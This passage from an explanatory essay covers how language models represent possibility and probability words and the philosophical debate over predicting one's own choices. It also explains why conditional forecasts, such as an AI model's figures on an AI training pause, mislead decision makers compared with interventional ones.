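The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. The gap between improbable and impossible events appeared later than the gaps between the other neighbouring categories. Young children similarly tend to judge improbable events impossible, and learn the difference as they grow up.

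These are differences between averages, so they don't provide a cut-off for classifying a single sentence. The models' surprisals also stopped matching human ratings near zero. People rated nearly all impossible and inconceivable events there, but the surprisals for those events varied widely.

### When related words mislead a model

Word choice can reverse the result. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…", which could end in "doctor", "patient", "guest", "medication" or "stamp". The last two make the sentence impossible, because only a living thing can discover a cure. But "medication", unlike "guest", is related to the rest of the sentence.

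A model scored a point whenever it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. Each comparison had 154 pairs of English sentences, and guessing would score 50%. These are the results for four of the models:

| Possible vs impossible ending | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B | BLOOM 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor vs stamp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| doctor vs medication | 98% | 94% | 97% | 91% |
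| patient vs stamp | 97% | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| patient vs medication | 79% | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| guest vs stamp | 79% | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| guest vs medication | 31% | 17% | 39% | 43% |

All the tested models scored below 50% on the last comparison in English, and BLOOM 1.7B did best. Gemma 2 9B preferred the impossible sentence in about five of every six pairs, which is too consistent to be guesswork. In Mandarin, no model scored above 50% on the equivalent comparison.

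Larger models didn't do better. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of a model called Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in training. Scores on the other comparisons generally improved with training, but the score on "guest vs medication" pairs never rose above chance.

The results show that string probability is an unreliable test of whether an event is possible. After "cure" and "disease", the topic alone makes "medication" a sensible guess at the next word, so a high probability for it doesn't mean that a model has no information about whether medicines make discoveries. The models were all base models, which have had only pretraining, and the sentences covered only one kind of impossibility.

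### Finding the category inside the model

*Is This Just Fantasy?* describes a way to look for the distinction without relying on string probabilities. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers looked for a direction in these numbers that separates two categories. For probable and impossible events, the method has five steps:

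1. Take a pair of sentences from Hu and colleagues' items, such as "Someone chilled a drink using ice." and "Someone chilled a drink using fire."
2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record the hidden state at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the impossible sentence's hidden state from the probable one's.
4. Average these differences over all the pairs. Whatever is specific to drinks or cakes should mostly cancel out. The result is a modal difference vector.
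5. To classify a new pair, multiply each sentence's hidden state by the vector, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the probable one.

If r⁺ and r⁻ are the hidden states of a pair, the vector v is the average of r⁺ − r⁻ over the pairs, and a new sentence with hidden state r scores r · v. Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If v is (3, −1), a sentence with hidden state (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and one with (1, 2) scores 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, so the first sentence counts as the probable one.

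The researchers built a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories. To choose the layer, they repeatedly held back a fifth of the items and checked which layer's vector classified them best. They then tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters (Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B), the vectors matched or beat string probabilities on every pair of categories tested. The vectors were also reliable on the kind of sentence for which string probabilities had been misleading in Michaelov and colleagues' work. They generalized to new kinds of impossibility, such as people born with wings and laptops that buy teachers. In smaller models, results were mixed, and string probabilities separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did.

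The vectors also predicted human disagreement. The researchers used them to estimate what share of people would call an event possible, and made the same estimate from string probabilities. These are some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to…" | People who said "possible" | Estimate from vectors | Estimate from string probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
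| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The estimates from string probability hardly change between staying awake for five hours and staying awake for five years. The estimates from the vectors fall, as they should, but 25% is still too high for five years.

A simple explanation fits all three studies. A string's probability depends on the modal category of the event it describes, as Hu and colleagues found, but also on how related its words are, and relatedness can outweigh the category. The vectors recover some of the information that the string probability obscures.

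The comparison somewhat favours the vectors, because the researchers built them from labelled examples, while the string probabilities used none. The categories also differ between studies. Michaelov and colleagues call a medication's discovery impossible, whereas *Is This Just Fantasy?* counts it as inconceivable. The vectors' success on those sentences therefore doesn't show that they can separate improbable events from physically impossible ones in equally difficult cases. That distinction was the last to emerge as models got larger and trained for longer. The vector for it is also hard to interpret, because it correlated with several different human ratings, including how likely an event was and how easy it was to picture.

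The biggest gap for forecasting is that none of these sentences came with evidence. Whether a flood is merely possible depends on whether the exam hall is on a hill or next to a rising river. The vectors can distinguish events that are strange in general, but nobody in these studies tested whether they respond to facts about a particular case.

### Reasoning with "might" and "probably"

A model also has to draw the right conclusions from "probably" and "might". On a common account, "probably" means that the probability is above one half, and "might" means that it is above zero, or at least not negligible. "Maya will probably pass" then supports "Maya might pass", because any probability above one half is also above zero.

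The reverse inference, from "might" to "probably", fails. The flood has a probability of 0.001, which is above zero but far below one half, so a flood might cancel the exam but probably won't. Even if "might" required a higher probability, such as 1%, an event with a 2% chance would be one that might happen but probably won't.

Two claims can each be probably true even when it's unlikely that both are. If Maya and a classmate each have a 55% chance of passing, and their results are independent, each will probably pass. But the chance that both pass is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, so they probably won't both pass.

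*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026) tested inferences like these with 14,320 yes-or-no questions. Across 29 models, 74.3% of answers were right when the question was whether "probably" implies "might", but only 44.7% were right when it was whether "might" implies "probably", which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Much of this comes from models favouring one answer. On the step from "probably" to "might", 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes", which is the right answer when the question is in its plain form. To correct for this, the researchers computed a "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions where the right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on questions where it is "no". A model that always says "yes" gets 0%, and random guessing gets 50%.

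| Model | Accepts valid inferences (plain questions) | Rejects invalid inferences (plain questions) | Competence floor (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 65% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 87% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 89% | 46% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 3% | 10% |

Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 50%. But the floor probably underrates the better models, because it includes negated questions such as "Does it not follow that Maya might pass?" If the inference is valid, the benchmark counts "no" as correct, but many English speakers would say "yes" to mean that it does follow. Models scored 29% on this wording. The researchers acknowledge that such questions are ambiguous.

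The plain questions are a fairer test. Gemma 4 31B made few mistakes on them, and Opus 4.7 was right almost nine times out of ten. Sonnet 4.6 accepted about a third of the invalid inferences, and its mistakes depended on the subject matter. It rejected the invalid inference from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably A and B" 96% of the time when the claims were about two people at one event, but only 56% of the time when they were about one person doing two things. Even on plain questions, only ten models did better than chance on both valid and invalid inferences. As in Liu and Cohan's study of hedges, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could.

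### Representing a difference without expressing it

Gemma 2 9B shows that a model's output may not reflect a distinction present in its hidden states. It gave the impossible sentence a higher string probability in 83% of the hardest pairs, yet the vectors of the five larger models, including Gemma 2 9B, reliably separated such pairs when taken together.

Here, a model represents a category if one fixed calculation on its hidden state gives different results for different categories, even for sentences the researchers didn't use to find the calculation. This doesn't mean that the category determines what the model writes.

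There is some evidence that modal difference vectors influence what a model writes. Gemma 2 2B's continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" normally included "spoon". When the researchers added a multiple of the vector for impossible events to the model's hidden states, it produced "new song", and the vector for inconceivable events produced "smile". The method was less successful with Llama 3.2 3B, which still suggested hitting a ball with a "bat" when the researchers steered it towards the inconceivable.

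An event's category is only one of the things that make a piece of text about it probable. Others include the text's topic and the habits of the people who wrote the training data, and for hedges those habits may matter most. People write "could" about chilling a drink with snow, a flooded exam hall and 5 °C of warming. A model might therefore write "could" for all three even if it represents them as very different kinds of event.

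When a model presents a remote possibility as a serious prospect, researchers can't tell why from its wording alone. They would have to read the model's vectors and also ask it to judge the same events in words, which none of these studies did. If the vectors were right but the words were wrong, teaching the model more about floods would probably not help, because the problem would be in how it chooses its words.

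## What is up to someone

Passing the exam is partly up to Maya, and a flood isn't. More precisely, an outcome is up to an agent if three conditions hold:

1. The agent is able to do each of at least two things.
2. The agent has not yet decided which of them to do.
3. The outcome differs with what the agent chooses.

The first two conditions define an option. On Saturday night, Maya is able to study on Sunday and able not to, and she hasn't made up her mind, so she has two options. The third condition connects those options to the exam result.

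### A measure of control

The third condition can hold by degrees. A simple measure is the gap between the highest and lowest values of P(outcome | do(option)), the probability of the outcome if the agent takes a given option. For Maya, the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A gap of 0 means her choice makes no difference to the probability, and a gap of 1 means she can either guarantee the outcome or prevent it.

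The "do" means that Maya takes the option regardless of what would normally lead her to it. So the gap leaves out any difference that arises only because diligent students tend both to study and to pass. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) applies the same idea to sequence models, which predict what comes next. A model that treats its own action as evidence about the world can reach false conclusions, so it should treat the action as an intervention and learn only from its effects.

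The gap doesn't depend on how likely Maya is to study. If her friend raised the estimated chance that she studies from 37.5% to 90%, Maya's overall chance of passing would rise from 55% to 76%, but the gap would still be 0.4. The gap does depend on which options we count. If we also count staying home on the day of the exam, which would make her chance of passing zero, the gap becomes 0.8. A claim about control should therefore name the options as well as the agent.

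Control is also different from uncertainty. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) imagines a patient whose genetic condition has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the gap is zero, so the patient has no control over it.

### An addiction, a committee and a boycott

Suppose a smoker has tried to quit ten times and started again each time. It is hard to tell whether she meets the first condition, because her record would look the same whether she couldn't resist or could have resisted and didn't. Smaller actions are easier to judge. She may not be able to decide tonight, once and for all, not to smoke for a year, but she can probably phone a clinic.

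Suppose, using invented figures, that a smoker has no chance of being a non-smoker in a year if she doesn't try, a 4% chance if she stops without help and a 12% chance if she joins a programme. Joining is up to her, but the gap between her best and worst options is only 0.12, so being a non-smoker next year is up to her only to a small degree. If her craving is so strong that she would smoke tonight whatever she decided, then not smoking tonight isn't one of her options, and we should leave it out of the calculation however much it would improve her health.

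How much a committee's decision is up to an agent depends on whether the agent is the whole committee or one of its members. Suppose three people sit on Maya's exam board and decide by majority whether to postpone the exam. For the board as a whole, the gap is 1. For one member, the gap depends on how the other two vote. If they vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of postponement is 75% when she votes for it and 25% when she votes against it, so her gap is 0.5. But if the other two always vote together, her gap is 0, even though each of them is still equally likely to vote either way.

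Suppose a company will withdraw a product only if five million customers stop buying it. Each customer's gap, the difference their choice makes to the probability of withdrawal, is close to zero. The gap for all the customers together would be 1 if they could choose as a group, but they have no meeting, vote or leader through which to do so. The withdrawal is therefore not up to them as a group, although it would happen if enough of them stopped buying the product. An organiser who could raise the probability from 1% to 6% by calling a boycott would have a gap of 0.05. If the customers formed an association whose decisions they all followed, the withdrawal would be up to the association.

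### Can Maya predict a choice she is still making?

Maya's friend thinks there is a 37.5% chance that she will study. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether Maya could hold such a probability herself while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi thought that she shouldn't, and summed up his view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). In the weak version, people who are deciding don't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended, they don't give their options any probabilities.

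The strong version also affects forecasts of what follows from the choice. If Maya gives herself a 55% chance of passing, and knows that it would be 80% if she studied and 40% if she didn't, she can work out the probability that she will study:

P(study) = (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.375

So if she can't have a probability for studying, she can't have one for passing either. Rabinowicz points out that this applies to every event whose probability depends on the choice. In Maya's case, the denominator is also the measure of her control. She could still forecast a flood, for which the gap is zero, but not anything even partly up to her.

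### Spohn's and Levi's arguments

Spohn's simpler argument, from 1977, has four premises:

1. People who are deciding choose the option they like best.
2. How much they like an option depends on what they expect to result from it and how much they like those results.
3. The probability that they will choose the option plays no part in this.
4. A model of decisions should contain only the beliefs and desires that show up in people's choices and preferences.

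Spohn concludes that such a model shouldn't contain probabilities for the options. Suppose Maya values passing at 10 and the effort of studying at −2. Studying is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should study whether she initially thinks the chance that she will is 37.5% or 90%.

Levi's argument is longer:

1. People can choose only between options that they regard as serious possibilities.
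2. Suppose Maya has probabilities for her options, and they match the odds at which she would bet on them.
3. If she is rational and prefers studying, those odds commit her to being certain that she will study.
4. Not studying is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so by the first step it isn't an option.
5. The same would happen in every decision. Only the best options would remain, and the rules of rational choice would never rule anything out.
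6. But those rules are supposed to rule out some of the available options.
7. So Maya shouldn't have such probabilities.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) argues that a person deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to her own options. She could do so without contradicting herself, as long as she didn't use the probabilities to evaluate bets or options, but Levi thinks they would then be useless for deciding.

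### What a bet on your own choice reveals

Levi's third step relies on an argument about betting. Normally, the price people will pay for a bet shows what they expect, as with the 55-cent ticket on Maya's exam.

This doesn't work if Maya bets on her own choice. Suppose job A is worth 10 to her and job B is worth 9, and someone offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if she takes job B. The bet would net her 4, so taking B is now worth 13. She should accept the bet and take job B, even if she was almost certain to choose A before the offer. Her willingness to bet reflects what she wants and doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to take job B.

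Two more bets show how misleading the odds can be:

| Bet on B | Price ÷ prize | Value of B with the bet | Value of A without it | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 5 | 20% | 13 | 10 | Accept and do B |
| Costs 0.2, pays 1 | 20% | 9.8 | 10 | Refuse and do A |
| Costs 9, pays 11 | 82% | 11 | 10 | Accept and do B |

The first two bets have the same odds, but Maya should accept one and refuse the other. If we read her choices as evidence of her beliefs, the second row implies that she gives B a probability of at most 20%, and the third implies at least 82%. Her choice should depend only on whether her net gain is more than 1, the difference in value between the jobs.

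Levi instead considers a bet that pays 5 if Maya takes job A, the better option. If she buys the bet for 5 or less and takes job A, the two together are worth at least 10, so she loses nothing by betting. If her probability for A is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize, it is 5 ÷ 5, or 100%. Levi gets the certainty in his third step from this calculation.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces the problem to Frank Ramsey's method of measuring beliefs by the gambles people accept. The method fails for a person's present choice because a gamble on that choice adds a reward to one of the options, but it still works for choices the person will make on another occasion.

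### Rabinowicz's and Hájek's replies

Rabinowicz objects that these arguments leave out Maya's doubts about what she will do. Accepting the first bet leaves her with 13 if she then takes job B, but only 9 if she takes job A. If q is the probability that she takes job B after accepting, the bet is worth 13q + 9(1 − q) to her. That is more than 10 only if q is above 25%, so her expectations about her own choice matter.

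Levi replies that "accept the bet and do B" is a single option, and that someone who has this option doesn't doubt that she can carry it out. That is a fair answer if Maya makes both choices at once, but not if she accepts the bet today and chooses the job tomorrow. Either way, the bet can't measure what she expected before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this, but concludes only that some probabilities don't correspond to betting odds.

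Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that might reveal Maya's expectations. She agrees to a price of 1 for a bet that pays 5 if she does B, and the other party then decides whether she has to buy the bet or sell it. If p is her probability of doing B, buying is worth 5p − 1 and selling is worth 1 − 5p. If she has no idea which she will have to do and wants to avoid an expected loss either way, she should agree only if p is exactly 20%. The deal gives her no reason to favour either job, because she doesn't know whether she will buy or sell. But Rabinowicz admits that people would usually have some idea which it would be, and then they would again have an incentive to favour one job.

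Hájek shows in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that bets can fail to measure beliefs even when no choice is involved. For example, Hájek is confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it.

Hájek also rejects several steps of Levi's argument. Rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may not yet know which option is best, and finding out is one reason to deliberate. Being certain that you won't do something also doesn't make you unable to do it. For example, a diner who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white.

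Another of Hájek's examples is hard to reconcile with the strong version. A diner who is still choosing can surely judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. If she can make these comparisons, it is not clear why she couldn't assign a numerical probability to each option.

Rabinowicz questions Spohn's claim that the probabilities people assign to their own choices are useless. He suggests that they can save time, because people needn't think long about an unattractive option they are very unlikely to choose. They can also be evidence about the world. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, a man can flee to Damascus or Aleppo, and believes that Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it seems that Death is in Aleppo, and the better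 Damascus looks.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which people keep updating their probabilities for their own acts in this way. It also reports an objection that the model includes whether someone rushes or procrastinates, which their preferences don't capture.

These replies are good arguments that Maya can have a probability for studying, but they are weaker against Spohn's third premise. In ordinary decisions, where the choice isn't evidence about anything else that matters, the probability makes no difference to which option is better. For example, Maya's 6 and 4 stay the same whatever she expects to do.

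### The same odds, but only one is up to you

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks Hájek refutes many of the arguments but misses the problem that makes the view attractive. Vavova borrows two cases from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. In the first, someone is thinking about running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions, so she has about a 30% chance of sticking to the training. In the second, she would certainly do the training, but places are awarded by lottery and she has a 30% chance of getting one.

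A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. But the runner would be wrong to treat her training like a lottery draw, because sticking to it is up to her, and treating it like a draw might even cause her to fail. On the other hand, if she accepts that she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to continue.

Vavova answers that deliberation "complicates" prediction without eliminating it. The runner should use the 30% as a sign of how hard the training will be. Smokers who know that most attempts to quit fail can likewise arrange support instead of trying to quit without it.

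It is less clear what probability the runner should give herself. Vavova suggests that she might be more confident than 30%, or might treat the 30% as a less reliable estimate than the lottery odds, but doesn't work out either idea in detail. Being more confident could make her forecasts badly calibrated. The measure of control separates the two cases without changing the 30%, because the runner's choices affect whether she completes the training but can't affect the lottery draw.

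### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that the two sides often mean different things by "credence" (a person's own probability), "agent" and "deliberation". The title refers to the strong view, which Hájek calls the DARC thesis, short for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".

Hájek objects that under this thesis, people's probabilities would vanish when they started deliberating and reappear when they finished. Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. Suppose Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something new and spends the afternoon working out what it means. Until she finishes, 75% is out of date and she has nothing to replace it with. We can say that she has no credence for now, or that she still has the old one but no longer relies on it.

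The word "agent" causes a similar problem. A phone assistant could predict what its owner will choose while the owner is still deciding. The owner alone may have no probability for the choice, but if the agent includes the phone, it has one.

Liu and Price find another disagreement of this kind between Levi and James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects Levi's thesis. For Joyce, a half-formed intention to study includes a belief that one will study, which grows stronger as one leans towards studying. In Ramsey's account, which Liu and Price see as close to Levi's, the intention is a separate state and the belief comes afterwards. The two accounts describe much the same process under different names. Joyce also agrees that it is a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should."

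However, Liu and Price defend one version of the thesis. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks you at breakfast whether you will have toast, and then whether you expect to order toast today. The first question asks you to decide. They argue that the second then just repeats the first, because you would answer both by considering whether you want toast. You can still predict whether you will order toast tomorrow. On this account, while you are making a choice, you cannot also predict it from evidence about yourself. Hieronymi's April 2026 draft gives reasons to doubt this claim.

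### Being certain before you decide

Hieronymi distinguishes between asking whether you *will* lose a match and asking whether *to* lose it. You answer the first question with evidence, such as your opponent's record, and the second by deciding, based on reasons for and against losing on purpose. Either answer can leave you expecting to lose.

Hieronymi then considers "happy cases", in which people predict that they will do what they have good reason to do. Suppose your best friend is sure that you will decide to adopt a child. You trust your friend's judgment, so you are sure too. But the decision is momentous, and you haven't made it yet. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, you don't have to forget what your friend said. If anything, you become more convinced that your friend knows you well.

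In the example, your certainty comes from your friend's word, not from your own view of the reasons. It is designed this way because an opponent might say that you are certain only because you have secretly decided already. Hieronymi's explanation is that a future can be "open", in the sense that it depends on your decision, without being uncertain.

If this is right, even the weak version of Levi's thesis is false. Levi could reply that not adopting is no longer an option for someone who is certain they will adopt. But you are still able not to adopt, and you haven't decided, so adopting and not adopting are both still options under the first two conditions. Those conditions allow you to guess what you will do, as long as you haven't made up your mind.

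In the happy cases, you expect to do what your reasons support. People like Professor Procrastinate, who should write a review but expects not to, raise a separate problem about what to advise. Even in the happy cases, though, you can be certain that you will decide to adopt and still have to make the decision.

### An agent who defies the forecast

Even an outside observer may be unable to predict a choice accurately if the person deciding sees the forecast. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell (2019) imagines a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, and a rebel named Bob. If the machine shows Bob a probability of 50% or more that he will do something, he doesn't do it, but if it shows him a lower probability, he does.

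If the machine shows 70%, Bob refuses, and if it shows 30%, he goes ahead. The closest it can get is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Every other number scores worse, however much the machine knows about Bob. Three assumptions therefore can't all be true:

- Some process can accurately predict the outcome of any process.
- Some process, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
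- The second process can use the first to get its prediction.

Askell thinks it is hard to reject the second or third assumption when Bob is responding to someone else's forecast, and is inclined to give up the first. This claim is weaker than Levi's in that it allows people to predict their own choices most of the time, but stronger in that it also limits what outsiders can predict. Askell doubts that this should worry us much, since it isn't surprising that a forecast can fail when it affects the thing being forecast.

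The limit applies to forecasts that Bob sees. A researcher who knows his rule and can read the machine's screen can predict exactly what he will do, as long as she doesn't tell him her prediction. If the screen shows 70%, she can be sure he will refuse.

### What a forecast can't decide for you

Under all of these arguments, a third party can still put a probability on someone's choice. Levi allows this, and also allows people to predict their own choices when they are not deliberating about them. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the player's choice. It includes probabilities that an outside observer bases on information such as past frequencies. Maya's friend can likewise give her a 37.5% chance of studying, and we can check calibration across many such forecasts.

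The two sides also agree that Maya can't settle whether to study just by reading that number. Spohn and Levi think the number has no useful role in her decision. Hájek, Rabinowicz and Hieronymi say she can believe it but would still have to choose. Even Bob doesn't get his decision from the forecast alone, because he also has to want to defy it.

The number can still be useful to Maya. She might realize from it that she tends to put off studying, and arrange to work with a classmate. But if she gives up on studying just because 37.5% is less than half, she has a 40% chance of passing when she could have had 80%.

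## Forecasts of outcomes that depend on a decision

An outsider who forecasts a decision often wants to forecast its results too. They can estimate how likely a disaster is if they learn that a law has passed, or how likely it is if someone makes the law pass. These estimates can differ so much that a law that halves the risk of disaster appears to multiply the risk.

*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-made forecasts, describes a case from 2026. The post's author played a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legal pause on training the most advanced AI models, and asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of a disaster, caused mainly by AI, with more than $1 billion in damage. Opus 5 put it at 62% if a pause became law before the end of 2026 and at 8% if it didn't.

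Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing. According to its explanation, a government in favour of rapid AI development would pass one within weeks only after some kind of shock. A billion-dollar disaster is also much more likely just after such a shock. Opus 5's forecasts therefore don't imply that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely, although most people would read them that way.

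### Why the forecast misleads a legislator

Both of Opus 5's numbers are conditional forecasts. The 62% is the probability of a disaster given that someone finds out that the pause has passed, and it is coherent. Together, the two numbers imply an overall chance of 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08, or about 8.8%. An insurer who hears on the radio that the pause has passed should raise her estimate well above 8.8%, because the news is a sign that something has gone badly wrong.

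A legislator is deciding whether to help make the pause happen, and voting for it doesn't cause the shock. So she needs an interventional forecast, P(disaster | do(pause)), the same kind of number as Maya's 80% if she studies and 40% if she doesn't. The post's author calls Opus 5's forecast well reasoned and says the problem was the question. That seems fair, since the author had asked for P(B|A), the notation for a conditional probability.

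An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two forecasts can be. Suppose a shock has a probability of 2%. The law passes with probability 50% after a shock and 0.5% otherwise. A disaster has a probability of 90% after a shock and 5% otherwise, and the law halves both figures. In 100,000 possible worlds, we would expect roughly these numbers:

| | Worlds with the law | Disasters in them | Worlds without it | Disasters in them |
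|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 | 900 |
| No shock | 490 | 12 | 97,510 | 4,876 |
| Total | 1,490 | 462 | 98,510 | 5,776 |

The conditional forecasts in the bottom row are about a 31% chance of a disaster with the law (462 ÷ 1,490) and about a 6% chance without it (5,776 ÷ 98,510). Yet the law halves the risk in each row above. The totals reverse this because 67% of the worlds with the law have had a shock, compared with 1% of the worlds without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

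For the interventional forecasts, the chance of a shock stays at 2% whether or not the law passes:

P(disaster | do(law)) = 0.02 × 0.45 + 0.98 × 0.025 = 0.0335

P(disaster | do(no law)) = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

So passing the law cuts the risk from 6.7% to about 3.4%, while *learning* that it has passed raises the estimated risk to 31%. The two calculations differ only in the weight given to the shock.

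If the law has no effect and the other numbers stay the same, the conditional forecasts become 62% with the law and 6% without it, very close to Opus 5's figures. The interventional forecast is 6.7% either way. Opus 5's figures are compatible with a pause that has no effect and, under other assumptions about shocks, with one that helps or harms. We would have to ask Opus 5 directly which effect it expected, and the post doesn't include an answer.

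The two kinds of forecast agree once the forecaster knows whether there has been a shock. The law cuts the risk from 90% to 45% if there has been one, and from 5% to 2.5% if there hasn't. More generally, forecasters learn nothing extra from a decision if they already know everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. Most remedies are attempts to get closer to that situation.

### FutureSearch's remedy

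FutureSearch sells what it calls decision forecasts, which are meant to give the interventional number. According to the post, they work only under four conditions:

- A specific person is deciding. If it's a committee, the forecaster starts to think about what would bring the members round, and so about the state of the world behind the decision.
- The decider supplies the context, such as a grant application.
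- The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to guess how the world will change before it.
- The decision is hard to undo. If a law that fails this month could pass next month, "no law" includes many worlds that soon have one.

According to the post, these conditions come from practice, not theory, but the shock example suggests why the second and third might help. If a forecaster knows what the decider knows, and there is little time for anything to change, the forecaster learns little from the decision. The decision can still be informative if the decider keeps a reason private. For instance, a foundation might turn down an application after a worrying phone call and never mention the call to the forecaster.

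The method is a paragraph added to the prompt of FutureSearch's ordinary forecasting system. The user names an outcome and a list of alternatives, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000. The paragraph tells the model to imagine that it is in the room with the decision maker, will influence the decision, and has to forecast the outcome under each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The model should count every later consequence, including other people's reactions, rather than assume that everyone else carries on as before. The method doesn't use a causal diagram or a list of variables to control for.

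The instruction about reactions matters because a signal can have real effects. If a foundation announces a grant, other donors may take it as a sign of quality and give money too. The grant causes those extra donations, so they belong in an interventional forecast. They would disappear if the foundation gave anonymously. The foundation's choice may also show that the project was already good, but the grant didn't cause that. The paragraph printed in the post doesn't explain this difference. FutureSearch's documentation page *Decision* does include, among its default assumptions, that the forecast should follow mechanisms and ignore what the choice would reveal.

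The pause on AI training fails at least two of the four conditions, because hundreds of people would vote on it and Congress could repeal it. FutureSearch admits in the post that it didn't fix this example. The company is less cautious in its documentation. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends decision forecasts for conditions that the user controls, but *Forecast a Decision* recommends them for anyone's decision, including a regulator's or a government's. A user who follows the wider advice could ask about the pause and get an answer that looks causal even though the pause doesn't meet the conditions.

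A single legislator can back the law but cannot pass it alone. With the invented numbers, if her support raised the law's chance of passing by 1 percentage point, with or without a shock, it would lower the chance of a disaster by about 0.03 percentage points.

### What the company's evidence covers

FutureSearch says its forecaster has a proven record, and the record is good. On FutureSearch's own benchmark of 2,386 resolved questions, its best system had a Brier score of 0.116, slightly better than Claude Opus 5's 0.120. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page repeats results from this benchmark but takes them from the company. In tests run by outside organisations, FutureSearch came second of 284 in a summer 2026 tournament for forecasting bots on Metaculus, and its best bot ranked 19th of 506 on the ForecastBench leaderboard.

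These tests all cover ordinary forecasts, in which someone waits to see whether an event happens. They don't show that the system can predict what a decision would change. The post's only evidence that it can is the company's impression, from reading the model's reasoning, that decision forecasts work about as well as advice from a great human forecaster.

The main application so far is grantmaking. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, whose author discloses working for FutureSearch, starts from a version of the shock problem: a donation is evidence that a project will succeed, because the donor wouldn't have funded it otherwise. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* covers 18 proposals for AI safety projects. For each, the system forecast whether some outside body would take a costly, documented action based on the project's work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign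 group, that means getting 250 members of parliament to sign its public statements. These are five of the results:

| Organisation | Full request | Chance with no grant | With part of it | With all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 25% | 31% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 16% | 27% |
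| PauseAI US | $450,000 | 7% | 10% | 15% |

A donor who wanted a likely success would choose Tarbell, but a donor who wanted to make a difference might prefer ControlAI, where the full grant adds 31 points. Dividing by cost changes the picture again. Tarbell's 3 points come to about 1.8 for every $100,000, and Transluce's 10 points to about 0.5. (The outcomes differ, so even this isn't a fair ranking.)

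Nobody can yet say whether the gaps are accurate, because the outcomes won't be known until the end of 2028. Even then, each organisation will have received only one amount of money, so the forecasts for the other amounts will be hard to score.

### The same problem in prediction markets

People who run prediction markets have known about this problem for years. In a conditional market, people bet on an outcome, but get their money back unless some other event happens first. The price then gives the probability of the outcome given that event.

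*Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 blog post by Dynomight, discusses a market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon that year. Its prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could lead to air battles and escalation, and Dynomight thinks this is probably the right explanation. But the same prices could arise if the zone itself were harmless, because declaring one would suggest that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might also send in tanks.

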